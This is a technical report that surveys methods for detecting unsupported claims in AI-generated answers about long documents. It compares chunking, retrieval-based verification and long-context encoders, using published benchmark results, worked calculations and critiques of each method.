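Requiring more than one supporting chunk can reduce the harm from false support. A developer can do this by replacing the maximum score with the average of the *k* highest scores. If scores are close to either 0 or 1 and *k* is 2, an average clearly above 0.5 requires two supporting chunks. With the 1% rate from the earlier calculation, the share of unsupported claims that pass falls from 39% to 9% with 50 chunks, and from 87% to 60% with 200.

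Requiring two supporting chunks works badly for claims with a single supporting passage, because such a claim passes only if the checker mistakenly finds support in another chunk. With 50 chunks, the checker would flag 64% of these claims, compared with 6% under the maximum rule. The two-chunk requirement is therefore a poor fit for contracts, since the evidence for a statement in ContractNLI is usually one or two spans. It might suit sources that repeat their main points, such as several news reports about the same event.

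*SummaC* has a second variant that learns how much weight to give each level of score. It sorts the scores for a summary sentence into 50 equal ranges and counts how many article sentences fall into each. With five ranges instead of 50, for example, the first summary sentence in the table above would have two scores below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6 and one above 0.8. A small trained layer, with one weight for each range, turns the counts into a single score. This variant raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%. But the counts grow with the length of the source, so weights learned from news articles may not suit much longer texts. This may be one reason the variant scored 50.9% on ScreenEval.

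A developer can also keep using the maximum score and raise the threshold as the number of chunks grows. This works only if the scores separate doubtful cases from clear ones. *MiniCheck* notes that most checkers give scores near the extremes, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. In the Napoleon example, the threshold would have to be between 0.97 and 0.99 to reject the altered name and still accept the correct one.

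Lattimer and colleagues found that SCALE's scores matched the observed frequencies better with chunks of 500 to 1,000 tokens than with chunks under 400, which should make a threshold more dependable. A developer needs to set the threshold using labelled examples with sources as long as the real ones, because a threshold that works for five chunks will be too lenient for 50.

Newer encoders with higher input limits reduce the problem because they need fewer chunks. A 20,000-token contract makes 50 chunks of 400 tokens but only three of up to 8,000. If the error rate per chunk stayed at 1%, the share of unsupported claims that pass would fall from 39% to 3%. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because a longer chunk contains more passages that could mislead the model, which probably raises the error rate.

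### Support spread over several chunks

Dispersed evidence can cause a false alarm even if the model judges every chunk correctly. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that contains four rules, in this order:

- Only the free-trial plan is eligible for a promotional extension.
- Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
- The free trial lasts 14 days.
- Eligible users may request one promotional extension of seven days.

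An assistant answers that verified new users can get a one-time, seven-day extension of the free trial. The claim is true, but confirming it requires every rule in the policy except the one about 14 days. If the checker reads the policy in two-sentence chunks that overlap by one sentence, each of the three chunks lacks part of the evidence. The checker therefore finds no support in any of them and wrongly flags the claim.

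Overlapping chunks help only when the pieces of evidence are close together. Splitting the claim further would let each part match a chunk, but the checker might then pass parts that don't belong together, as with the deadline for spare parts in the previous section.

RT4CHART, the checker that Yu and colleagues built, adds a second reading of the full text:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, one sentence at a time, without seeing the source.
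2. A language-model judge compares each claim with windows of 25 sentences that overlap by 10. If any window contradicts the claim, the provisional label is "contradicted". Otherwise the label is "entailed" if any window supports the claim, and "not in context" if none does.
3. The judge checks each claim again with the full text. If a window supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that window as a hint, but the judge has to find the evidence afresh. If no window did, it searches without a hint.
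4. The answer fails if any claim in it fails.

The checker was tested on two datasets that correct the labels in RAGTruth. RAGTruth++ covers 408 of the answers, and re-annotation raised the number of marked hallucinations in them from 86 to 865. RAGTruth-Enhance covers 2,675 answers. A language model flagged disagreements with the original labels in 1,546 of these, and two of the researchers reviewed the flagged answers.

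The table compares the full procedure with simpler versions. The single prompt gives the judge the full source and answer at once.

| Dataset | Procedure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | Single prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| RAGTruth++ | Claims and windows | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| RAGTruth++ | Claims and windows, then full text | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Claims and windows | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
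| RAGTruth-Enhance | Claims and windows, then full text | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |

The second reading raised recall on both datasets, but on RAGTruth-Enhance lower precision cancelled the gain. Yu and colleagues suggest that it helps most when supporting evidence is spread over several windows. The figures don't fit this explanation well. Accepting true claims like the one about the free trial would reduce false alarms and raise precision, but precision fell slightly on one dataset and by three points on the other. The second reading seems mostly to have caught unsupported claims that the checker had wrongly judged some window to support, an error the maximum rule makes more likely.

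The RT4CHART paper credits most of the method's improvement to splitting the answer and the source. This is plausible for locating errors. On RAGTruth++, the full procedure's marked text had an F1 of 0.404 against the annotators' marks, compared with 0.081 for the single prompt. For the verdict on the whole answer, splitting added only 0.013 to F1, and the second reading added another 0.036. Results from three identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.014, so the gain from splitting could be chance.

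Window size had a clearer effect. The table shows results on RAGTruth-Enhance and the number of windows each setting would produce from a 40-sentence source.

| Sentences per window | Overlap | Windows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 6 | 0.636 | 0.895 | 0.743 |
| 15 | 5 | 4 | 0.679 | 0.907 | 0.777 |
| 25 | 5 | 2 | 0.768 | 0.904 | 0.830 |
| 25 | 10 | 2 | 0.772 | 0.921 | 0.840 |
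| 35 | 5 | 2 | 0.778 | 0.909 | 0.838 |
| 35 | 10 | 2 | 0.771 | 0.902 | 0.831 |

Small windows hardly changed recall but caused many more false alarms. This matches the calculation for contradictions, since each extra window is another chance to wrongly judge a true claim contradicted. Small windows also leave out context, which could also cause false alarms. But the two 15-sentence settings differ only in their overlap, and the one with more windows had lower precision.

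The results also depended on which model was the judge. Those above come from GPT-4o mini, which cost about one cent per answer. With GLM-4.7, a more expensive model, F1 rose to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but fell to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance, where precision dropped to 0.663. The LettuceDetect encoder had an F1 of 0.371 on RAGTruth++ and 0.681 on RAGTruth-Enhance. It was precise on both but detected only 23% of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth++.

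RAGTruth's inputs are short enough that the judge could have read each source whole. So the experiments show that splitting can help, especially in locating errors, even when the source fits in the judge's input. They give little evidence about sources that split into 50 or 200 chunks. The second reading also needs a judge that can read the full text. If the source is too long for that, the nearest substitute is SeNtLI's step of joining the most relevant sentences and judging the claim again.

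### Letting the model combine the chunks

The methods so far judge a whole claim or sentence against each chunk. *Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder from the company Galileo that combines support from different chunks for each token of the answer. In the paper's example, an answer says that Washington, D.C., the capital of the US, was founded in 1791. One part of the source says that Washington is the capital, and a distant part gives the founding date. No single chunk supports the whole sentence, so a checker that gives one verdict per chunk would flag it as unsupported.

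Luna cuts the source into windows and reads each one together with the question and the full answer, in inputs of 512 tokens. It gives each answer token *j* a support probability *p*ᵢⱼ in each window *i*. It then takes each token's maximum over the windows, and the lowest of these over the answer:

support of token *j* = max over *i* of *p*ᵢⱼ

support of the answer = min over *j* of the support of token *j*

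One window supports "capital" and another supports "1791", so the sentence passes. The final minimum is strict at the token level, since one poorly supported token is enough to flag the answer.

Belyi and colleagues measured how performance on answers about legal contracts changed with contract length. They compared Luna with a version that gives one prediction for the whole answer instead of one per token. The table shows the change from each version's result on the shortest contracts.

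| Contract length in tokens | Test items | Luna | One prediction per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 16,000 | 209 | −13% | −21% |
| More than 16,000 | 78 | −32% | −44% |

Combining support by token slowed the decline but did not stop it. Four checkers based on GPT-3.5 lost between 4% and 12% in the middle group, so Luna's loss there was no smaller than theirs. The GPT-3.5 checkers failed completely beyond 16,000 tokens because the contracts exceeded the model's input limit.

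The figures for the longest contracts are rough. Only about 6% of the legal answers contain a hallucination, which would be about five of the 78. GPT-4-turbo, not people, supplied the labels, and it may have made more mistakes on longer contracts.

Token-level support can also come from clauses that don't belong together. In the spare-parts example, one clause could support "deliver spare parts" while the clause about manuals supports "within ten days". Luna processes the whole answer with every window, so it may detect that the ten days apply to something else. But it never compares the two clauses directly if they are in different windows.

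Liu, Halder and colleagues combine information from every chunk before judging the answer. Their checker splits the source into up to 32 chunks of 256 tokens and the answer into up to eight. An encoder turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. An attention layer learns how much weight to give each vector in relation to the others and combines them. A classifier then gives one verdict on the whole answer. Because the attention layer compares chunks instead of tokens, the method needs far less computation than reading everything at once.

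No suitable dataset existed, so they made one from summaries of book chapters. The chapters average 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505. In about half the summaries, GPT-4o either added an invented sentence or rewrote one to contradict the original. The new encoder's reported balanced accuracy was 67.2%. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.4% when given the chapter and summary in one prompt. RefChecker, which uses the same model but first splits the summary into claims, scored 54.0%, and AlignScore was also close to chance.

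The encoder's lead over GPT-4o-mini may be smaller than it looks. The paper also lists a precision of 54.5% and a recall of 73.2% for the encoder. Since 48% of the test summaries are faithful, these figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 58% if they describe the "faithful" class. They probably do, because the same calculation reproduces the published results for GPT-4o-mini and RefChecker. The 67.2% may come from a different threshold, in which case the encoder's advantage in accuracy could be anywhere from one point to ten.

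Its advantage in speed is clearer. It processed 18.6 summaries a second on eight graphics processors, while GPT-4o-mini took more than a second for each. But the encoder has to train on examples from the field where it will be used. In the tested setup, it also reads at most 8,192 tokens of source, no more than ModernBERT can read at once. Liu, Halder and colleagues calculate that one attention layer could handle 512 chunks of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens, though they did not test texts longer than their book chapters. The model would still have to reduce each chunk to one vector before comparing it with the answer, and could easily lose a detail such as a notice period in doing so.

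## What follows from retrieving passages for each claim

Retrieve-then-verify needs far fewer comparisons than checking every claim against every chunk. For the example contract, checking an answer with 20 claims against three passages per claim takes 60 runs of an entailment model instead of 1,000. But a passage that the search misses can't affect the verdict, just as text lost to truncation can't.

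### From claim to verdict

A typical system works as follows.

1. Software splits the document into passages, often single sentences.
2. An embedding model turns the claim and each passage into vectors. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The software ranks the passages by cosine similarity to the claim, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
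4. It keeps the *k* highest-ranked passages.
5. It adds the sentences before and after each one, so that pronouns and references make sense.
6. The checker judges the claim against these snippets, either one at a time or joined together.

Steps 2 and 3 are embedding search. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight. It is good at matching exact terms such as names, while embedding search can match "terminate" to a clause about "ending the agreement". Hybrid search merges the two rankings. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the claim with each of the top few dozen passages and reorders them, but it can't recover a passage that the first search left out.

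Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, applied this procedure to summaries of scientific articles. For each summary sentence *s*ⱼ, their method finds the three most similar source sentences and joins each to its two neighbours, giving snippets *t*ⱼ₁, *t*ⱼ₂ and *t*ⱼ₃. An existing metric scores the sentence against each snippet. The method keeps the highest score and averages these over the *J* sentences of the summary:

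score = (1/*J*) × Σⱼ max over *k* = 1, 2, 3 of metric(*s*ⱼ | *t*ⱼₖ)

Their tests used BARTScore, a metric that measures how likely a language model would be to write the sentence after reading the snippet. Scoring 15 summaries took 8 seconds with the search and 125 seconds when the researchers skipped it and used every source sentence. The search also slightly improved agreement with human labels, raising Kendall's tau from 0.575 with every sentence to 0.61 with three snippets. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

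However, these labels favour the method because the annotators didn't read the articles. For each summary sentence, they saw two snippets picked by an embedding search, so a passage that the search missed could not count against the checker. On LongEval, a set of 40 summaries whose annotators considered the whole article, tau was only 0.29, not far above the 0.22 that BARTScore got with a truncated article.

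Zhong and Litman later ran newer checkers on both sets. GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck trailed LongDocFACTScore on the snippet-based labels but beat it on LongEval, where they reached 0.51 and 0.58. The greater general strength of newer models doesn't by itself explain this reversal.

### How the search limits the checker

Retrieval recall is the share of needed passages that the search finds. The verifier is the model that judges the claim against the retrieved text. Suppose recall is 90% and the verifier accepts 95% of supported claims when it has the evidence. The checker then accepts about 0.90 × 0.95 = 86% of supported claims and flags roughly one in seven. Even a perfect verifier would only raise the acceptance rate to 90%. Under the strict rule, an answer with 20 supported claims would pass about 4% of the time if the errors were independent.

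If a claim needs three passages and the search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it finds all three 73% of the time (0.9³). The checker then accepts 69% of such claims. In practice, the misses probably aren't independent. The chance of finding all three could be anywhere from 70%, if the search never misses more than one passage per claim, to 90%, if it always finds either all three or none.

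*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that checking the claim "the founder of Acme was born in France" needs three passages. One states that Mira founded Acme, another that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is a city in France. The third mentions neither Acme nor Mira, so a search based on the claim could easily rank it below other passages about France.

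They also measured recall on claims from the fact-checking datasets FEVER and FEVER 2.0. The verifier received at most eight passages per claim, and the table shows how many claims had a complete set of annotated evidence in those passages.

| Collection searched | Search | FEVER (66 claims) | FEVER 2.0 (62 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 passages | Hybrid | 65 | 62 |
| 20.8 million Wikipedia passages | Hybrid | 54 | 55 |
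| 20.8 million Wikipedia passages | Keyword | 43 | 43 |

A single long document has hundreds or thousands of passages, so recall there probably lies between the first two rows.

The missing evidence made surprisingly little difference to the accuracy of the verdicts. With hybrid search, the model judged 57 of the 66 FEVER claims correctly using the small collection and 56 using all of Wikipedia, even though it had complete evidence for 11 fewer claims with all of Wikipedia. Wikipedia often repeats a fact on several pages, so the search may have found the same fact in another passage, or the model may have known the answer from its training. Contracts usually state each term once, so the 86% calculation probably fits them better.

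The model did much worse on the datasets' 65 claims labelled "not enough information". It judged 49 correctly with the small collections but only 14 with all of Wikipedia, and nearly all the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". For 39 of these claims, the small collections contained nothing on the subject, while Wikipedia had many related passages that could mislead the model. Some of the new verdicts may have been right, since annotators can overlook evidence in a collection that large.

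Given this result, checking three retrieved passages instead of 50 chunks probably reduces the risk of finding false support by much less than the difference in number suggests. The search picks the passages that most resemble the claim, and those are the most likely to mislead the verifier.

Another way to raise recall is to search again, using what the first search found. After learning that Mira was born in Alder, a system can look up which country Alder is in. *HyperProve* (2026) tests this on three sets of questions that need several passages. Its top ten results contained between 82% and 98% of the needed passages, and later searches added 41 percentage points on average. Pavlíček and colleagues saw almost no benefit on FEVER, because its claims usually need just one passage. A system that could request missing facts completed the evidence for one more claim across the two datasets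 and made more than twice as many model calls.

### Missing support and missing exceptions

If the search misses the only passage that supports a claim, the checker flags the claim as unsupported. This is a false alarm, which a user can correct by opening the document. If the search misses a passage that contradicts or qualifies the claim, the checker should still flag the claim when none of the retrieved text seems to support it. But if some of the text does seem to support it, the checker passes a false claim, and the user has no reason to look further.

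Suppose the exception in the example contract reads "Clause 4 does not apply to the persons listed in Schedule B", and Schedule B lists the recipient's staff. The false claim that the recipient may not share the information even with its own employees closely resembles the ban in clause 4 but shares almost no words with the exception. A search for three passages might return the ban and two other clauses about confidentiality, and the verifier would then pass the claim.

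Failing to retrieve a contradicting passage is also risky when no passage supports the claim, because models reject contradicted claims more reliably than claims the text doesn't mention. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), seven language models checked claims about court decisions and accepted 4.3% of those the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't mention. Without the contradicting passage, the retrieved text no longer mentions the claim, so the rate of missed errors could more than triple. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different claims.

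Similarity search often finds contradictions. For example, a clause requiring 60 days' notice is very similar to a claim about 30 days' notice. *CaseFacts* (2026) found that conflicts between claims from different court cases were concentrated among pairs with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more. But similarity doesn't reliably indicate which of two conflicting passages is right. In *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), six embedding models ranked a current fact above an outdated one that contradicted it only 46% to 56% of the time, which is about chance.

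A contradicting passage is therefore likely to rank near the top, but if *k* is small, several passages that make the same point may fill the available places and exclude it. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) describes a claim that the end of the film *Inception* was a dream. Both people and automated systems relied on the top-ranked passages, which contained evidence against the claim, and overlooked that the ending is open to dispute.

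Some contradictions take reasoning to find. In an example from *MRMR* (2025), a car is driving 3 metres behind another, and the system has to find the rule about safe distances that the driver is breaking. Most retrieval benchmarks don't test this. They reward finding supporting evidence, according to *MRMR*, or the most similar text, according to *SparseCL* (2024). A high score on one of them is weak evidence that a search tool will find the exceptions in a contract.

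### Claims that no single passage can settle

Some claims are about the document as a whole, and better search doesn't help with them.

Retrieval can refute a claim that something is absent from a document, but it can't confirm one. If the claim "The agreement contains no non-compete clause" is false, a single non-compete clause disproves it. If the claim is true, no passage states it. The search returns the closest clauses, perhaps on confidentiality or exclusivity, and these can't show that the rest of the agreement has no non-compete clause.

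The developer has to decide how the verifier should label a claim that the retrieved passages don't address. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, explicitly tells its judge to label such claims "insufficient", never "refuted". Without that rule, the judge tended to confuse the two labels. The rule suits ordinary claims, but if a claim correctly says that the document lacks something, the rule labels it "insufficient", and a checker with only two labels would flag every such claim. The opposite rule, which treats a claim of absence as confirmed when the passages don't mention the thing, would pass false claims whenever the search missed the relevant clause.

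A claim that uses "only" is partly a claim about absence. "Only the supplier may terminate" means that the supplier may terminate and that nobody else may. A termination clause can confirm the first part, but confirming the second requires reading everything. Claims that use "all", "never" or "the first time" raise similar problems.

To check a total, the verifier needs every item in it. If an answer gives the sum of five payments from five different clauses and the search finds each clause 90% of the time, it finds all five only 59% of the time. If the search misses one, the verifier may calculate a different sum and reject a correct total. It may also accept a wrong total that leaves out the same payment.

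A claim about a whole plot, such as "she slowly loses faith in her brother", depends on many scenes that may never mention faith. So *LongNovel* describes finding errors in summaries of novels as comparing chapters rather than checking local facts. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) proposes a checker that uses the relationships between characters instead of relying only on similar passages.

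A developer could have software find claims that contain words such as "no", "only" and "total" and send them to a method that reads the whole document. This wouldn't work for claims about a plot, because they have no particular words to search for.

### Adding evidence until the verdict stops improving

LongDocFACTScore judges each snippet separately, so it can't combine evidence from distant places. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) uses word overlap to estimate how often summary sentences draw on more than one source sentence. In the four datasets it highlights, 18% to 48% did. Among these merged sentences, 64% of those in summaries of government reports and 71% of those in summaries of chemistry papers drew on source sentences spread over a stretch of 15 or more.

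Their checker, InFusE, chooses how much evidence to use for each summary sentence.

1. An entailment model scores every source sentence against the summary sentence, in both directions. The reverse direction helps to find source sentences that match only part of the summary sentence.
2. InFusE adds the two entailment scores and ranks the source sentences by the sum.
3. It takes the top sentence as evidence and has the model judge the summary sentence against it.
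4. It adds the next sentence and repeats the judgement, as long as the probability of "neutral" keeps falling.
5. When that probability stops falling, InFusE drops the last sentence added and uses the entailment score from the step before.

If the neutral probability goes from 0.70 to 0.40, then 0.15, then 0.18, InFusE uses the first three sentences. It used an average of 1.8 to 4.9 sentences, depending on the dataset.

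The table shows the average AUC over seven kinds of summary.

| Evidence for each summary sentence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole document, in chunks with averaged scores | 58.7% |
| SeNtLI, fixed number of sentences | 62.6% |
| Single best sentence | 63.8% |
| InFusE, fixed number of sentences | 65.0% |
| InFusE, with the stopping rule | 65.8% |

The stopping rule itself contributes less than one point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can stop too early. If the second sentence raises the neutral probability slightly, InFusE never tries the third, even if the third would have completed the evidence.

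This could be a particular problem for contracts. A clause that seems to support the claim outright brings the neutral probability close to zero, so the next sentence is unlikely to lower it further. InFusE would then stop before reaching an exception. SeNtLI has a better chance of including the exception because it also selects the sentences with the highest contradiction scores.

InFusE doesn't save computing time either. Because it scores every source sentence in both directions, a contract with 800 sentences would require about 1,600 runs of the model for each summary sentence. When Zhong and Litman reran it on longer summaries, its AUC averaged 60.8%, compared with 68.0% for a MiniCheck model that scored each summary sentence against the chunks of the source. InFusE uses a different, older entailment model, so the gap doesn't show that retrieval was at fault, only that careful selection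 of evidence didn't make up for the older model.

### Fitting the evidence into 512 tokens

*ORION Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial checker from Deepchecks, a company that evaluates language-model applications. The checker splits the answer into claims of up to 60 tokens, and a small classifier removes greetings, titles and other text that states no facts. The verifier, an entailment model, can read only 512 tokens, so the checker retrieves as many chunks as fit alongside each remaining claim. The verifier scores the claim against those chunks. The checker then combines the scores, giving more weight to low ones so that a few supported claims can't easily outweigh an unsupported one.

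The system had an F1 of 0.72 on RAGTruth with published models for search and entailment. Deepchecks' current version, with its own entailment model and unpublished changes to chunking and retrieval, reached 0.83. Neither version was trained on RAGTruth. RAG-HAT, a larger model trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.84, and the larger LettuceDetect encoder scored 0.79.

Results varied widely around the average. F1 was 0.90 on question answering and 0.86 on news summaries, but 0.72 on texts written from structured data, where more than a third of the flags were false alarms. Gerner and colleagues attribute the weaker result to formatted data being hard to chunk and to a lack of similar examples in their training set.

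They also acknowledge that a 512-token input limits the system to a few chunks, which lowers the chance of retrieving the right ones, and that the chunks may lack context. They expect both problems to be worse with the noisy documents of real applications. RAGTruth hardly tests either problem because its inputs are short.

### Whether harmless edits change the score

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested retrieval-based checking on longer sources. They used human-written summaries of science fiction stories (averaging about 6,000 tokens), judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (about 11,000) and collections of computer science papers (about 15,000). They had GPT-4o rewrite each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its meaning, then scored the originals and the rewrites with six metrics: AlignScore,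 MiniCheck, BARTScore, UniEval and the two variants from *SummaC*. A reliable metric should give an original and its rewrites about the same score.

The table shows mean scores on the legal summaries for two of the metrics.

| Version of the summary | AlignScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Synonyms | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.56 | 0.85 |
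| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Shorter text | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Equivalent negations | 0.38 | 0.40 |

AlignScore's average score fell by 0.14 when only the wording changed. A developer who set a threshold of 0.5 would accept the average original and reject the average paraphrase. MiniCheck's scores were much more stable, except with negations.

The drop in scores after negation edits may be partly justified. These edits were meant to preserve meaning, for example by replacing "expensive" with "not inexpensive", but an entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the edited sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for the other edits. Mujahid and colleagues argue that such contradictions can appear at the sentence level even when the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But one of their examples changes a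 statement that certain models learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not, and a good checker should give the edited version a lower score.

Adding neighbouring sentences made a large difference on the legal summaries. AlignScore's mean there was 0.36 with only the retrieved sentences, 0.52 with one neighbour on each side and 0.64 with two. MiniCheck's rose from 0.47 to 0.60. The *SummaC* variants, which rely on single sentences, barely changed. Legal arguments often run over several sentences, so a retrieved sentence may mean little without those around it.

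Mujahid and colleagues also measured how broad each claim was by averaging its similarity to every sentence in the source. In the legal and fiction sets, broad claims tended to score lower than specific ones, most clearly with AlignScore and BARTScore. This fits the difficulty with plots and other claims about a whole document. In the science set, many metrics gave broad claims higher scores, probably because several papers made the same point and the search had more than one chance to find it.

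The experiment measures stability but not accuracy, because it has no human labels for whether the claims are supported. A metric that gave every summary 0.7 would look perfectly stable. A higher score with more neighbours also doesn't prove that the checker improved, since the scores of unsupported claims might have risen just as much. But people wrote these summaries from the sources, so most of the claims are probably supported, and a good checker should score them highly.

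By that standard, MiniCheck's results suggest that retrieval substantially lowers performance. It scored 0.53 on the legal summaries when given retrieved sentences with one neighbour on each side. The 0.84 in the table apparently comes from giving it the full judgment, which fits within its 32,000-token input limit. On the fiction summaries, switching from retrieved sentences to the full text raised the mean from 0.15 to 0.56.

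## What follows from reading the whole document at once

A checker that takes the whole source as one input doesn't need to split it into chunks or search it. For the example contract, the checker processes the ban on disclosure, the exception for employees and the answer together, so it can in principle work out that the exception overrides the ban. Developers can extend an encoder to accept longer inputs, or use a large language model that already does.

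### What the whole document adds

A checker that reads the whole document can check several kinds of claim that the other methods can't. Checking the claim about the free-trial extension requires three separate rules, and a whole-document checker receives all three. It can add up five payments from five clauses. It can also confirm that only the supplier may terminate, or that a contract has no non-compete clause, because its input includes every clause that could prove otherwise.

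Current models often recognise that something is absent from a long text. In *HALC-Bench*, a test updated in August 2026, Dilmegani asked models about metrics that the target document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. A model that habitually answers "not in the document" would also do well on such questions, so these scores alone don't prove careful reading.

Reading the whole document at once also gives the checker one chance of error per claim instead of one per chunk. Even if it passed 30% of unsupported claims, it would pass fewer than the 39% calculated earlier for 50 chunks. But its error rate may be far higher on a long input than on a short one, and the arithmetic doesn't show how much higher.

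### Labelling the answer token by token

LettuceDetect, which labels each token of the answer, works as follows.

1. Software joins the source, the question and the answer into one sequence, with a marker between the parts.
2. The encoder turns each token into a vector that can reflect any other part of the sequence.
3. A small classification layer converts the vector of each answer token into a probability that the token is unsupported.
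4. Software merges neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans, which it can highlight for the user.
5. The answer fails if it contains at least one such span.

Training uses only the labels on answer tokens, so the model learns to label the answer and not the source. According to the source in one RAGTruth item, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The answer has "highest 75%", and the annotators marked just those two words. A developer doesn't have to split the answer into claims first, but the output doesn't show which source passage supports or contradicts a span.

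The larger LettuceDetect model has an overall F1 of 79% on RAGTruth, but its score varies widely between tasks. Kovács and Recski report 89% on texts written from structured data, 70% on question answering and 60% on news summaries.

LettuceDetect's encoder accepts 8,192 tokens, but Kovács and Recski trained the detector with a maximum of 4,096, and their documentation gives the supported length as "up to 4K tokens". The longest RAGTruth example has 2,632 tokens, so the detector was not trained on labelled examples longer than that.

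### Extending an encoder to 32,000 tokens

Liu, He and colleagues started from the smaller ModernBERT, with 149 million parameters, and raised its input limit from 8,192 tokens to about 32,000. They first had to change how the network represents position.

ModernBERT uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate parts of a token's vector according to its position. Part *i* turns by an angle θᵢ per token, so for two tokens *d* positions apart the difference is *d* × θᵢ. Parts that turn quickly distinguish neighbouring tokens, while parts that turn slowly distinguish distant ones. At distances above 8,192, the slow parts reach angles that never occurred in training, which is one reason for the erratic behaviour beyond the trained length. The remedy, a method called YaRN, slows those parts down:

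θᵢ′ = θᵢ / *s*, for the slowly turning parts

With *s* = 4, a distance of 32,768 tokens produces the same angle as 8,192 tokens did before. The angles are familiar to the network again, but it still has to learn to use information that far away.

The usual training method, masked language modelling, hides some tokens and has the network predict them from the rest. Nearby words are often enough. If a hidden word completes a common phrase, a passage 10,000 tokens earlier doesn't help predict it, and training can weaken the connections that reach so far. Liu, He and colleagues therefore chose some of the hidden tokens by finding ones that occur in both halves of a text and hiding the later occurrence, or by picking "anchor" tokens near the beginning and hiding their later repetitions. In their example, the first half of the input describes the Hubble Space Telescope, and the second half repeats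 the facts with the astronomer's name and the mission number hidden.

They also penalised changes to weights that mattered to the original encoder, a technique called elastic weight consolidation. Training minimises this quantity:

total loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Here *w*ᵢ\* is the original value of a weight, *w*ᵢ is its new value, and *F*ᵢ (the Fisher information) estimates how much the original predictions depend on that weight. Liu, He and colleagues set λ to 1,000. Moving a weight by 0.1 then adds 0.05 to the loss if *F*ᵢ is 0.01, but only 0.0005 if *F*ᵢ is 0.0001.

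Finally, they trained the extended encoder to detect errors, using 21,290 labelled examples from RAGTruth and two sets of short texts written from structured data. The model's page, llm-semantic-router's *ModernBERT-base-32k Hallucination Detector*, lists a maximum length of 8,192 tokens for this training. The detector therefore learned to recognise unsupported statements by training on short sources, and using it on longer ones relies on that skill carrying over.

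Two of their findings about training apply to detectors with any context length. Giving extra weight to the rare hallucinated tokens raised recall but caused many more false alarms. Adding more question-answering datasets had the same effect. In those datasets, 89% to 100% of the answers contain hallucinations, compared with 43% in RAGTruth.

### Speed and early exit

Running a long input through all 22 layers of the encoder takes time, so Liu, He and colleagues added small classifiers after layers 6, 11 and 16, each trained to reproduce the full model's predictions. A developer can stop the encoder at one of these layers to save time, but loses some accuracy. The table shows the time per input on one AMD MI300X, a data-centre graphics processor, with several inputs processed together.

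| Input length | All 22 layers | Stop after layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 2.1 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 16,000 tokens | 32 ms | 24 ms |
| 24,000 tokens | 63 ms | 47 ms |

The paper says the speedup from early exit grows with length, but these times give a factor of 1.4 for the shortest inputs and 1.3 for the longest. Stopping after layer 16 lowered F1 on a validation set from 95.5% to 92.8%, stopping after layer 11 lowered it to 81.2%, and stopping after layer 6 lowered it to 48.2%. The relative losses are more informative than the scores, because the full model's F1 on RAGTruth's test set was only 77.0%.

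Even at full depth, a 24,000-token check takes about a sixteenth of a second. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, a December 2025 post from the software project behind this detector, gives a time of two to five seconds per request for a GPT-4 judge.

### Testing the truncation result

To measure the benefit of a higher input limit, Liu, He and colleagues collected stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote answers from these documents, and the researchers had errors inserted into half of the answers. The test set has 337 items averaging about 17,500 tokens. LettuceDetect is the model in the comparison with an 8,000-token limit.

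| | 32,000-token detector | 8,000-token detector |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs truncated | 0 | 320 (95%) |
| Recall | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The paper doesn't specify whether these scores count tokens or whole answers. A recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.50 imply a precision of about 0.46. If the scores counted whole answers, half of which contain errors, the new detector would flag 55% of the bad answers and about 64% of the good ones, which is worse than guessing. The scores more likely count tokens, in which case the F1 of 0.50 is close to the same detector's 0.53 on RAGTruth. This suggests the detector performs almost as well on longer inputs.

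The baseline's recall of 0.06 is harder to interpret. Liu, He and colleagues attribute it to evidence lying outside the truncated input. But when evidence is missing, correct statements lose their support too, so a detector trained to mark unsupported text should flag more of the answer, not less. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built a test set of answers containing computer code and restored definitions that truncation had removed, because correct names would otherwise have looked invented.

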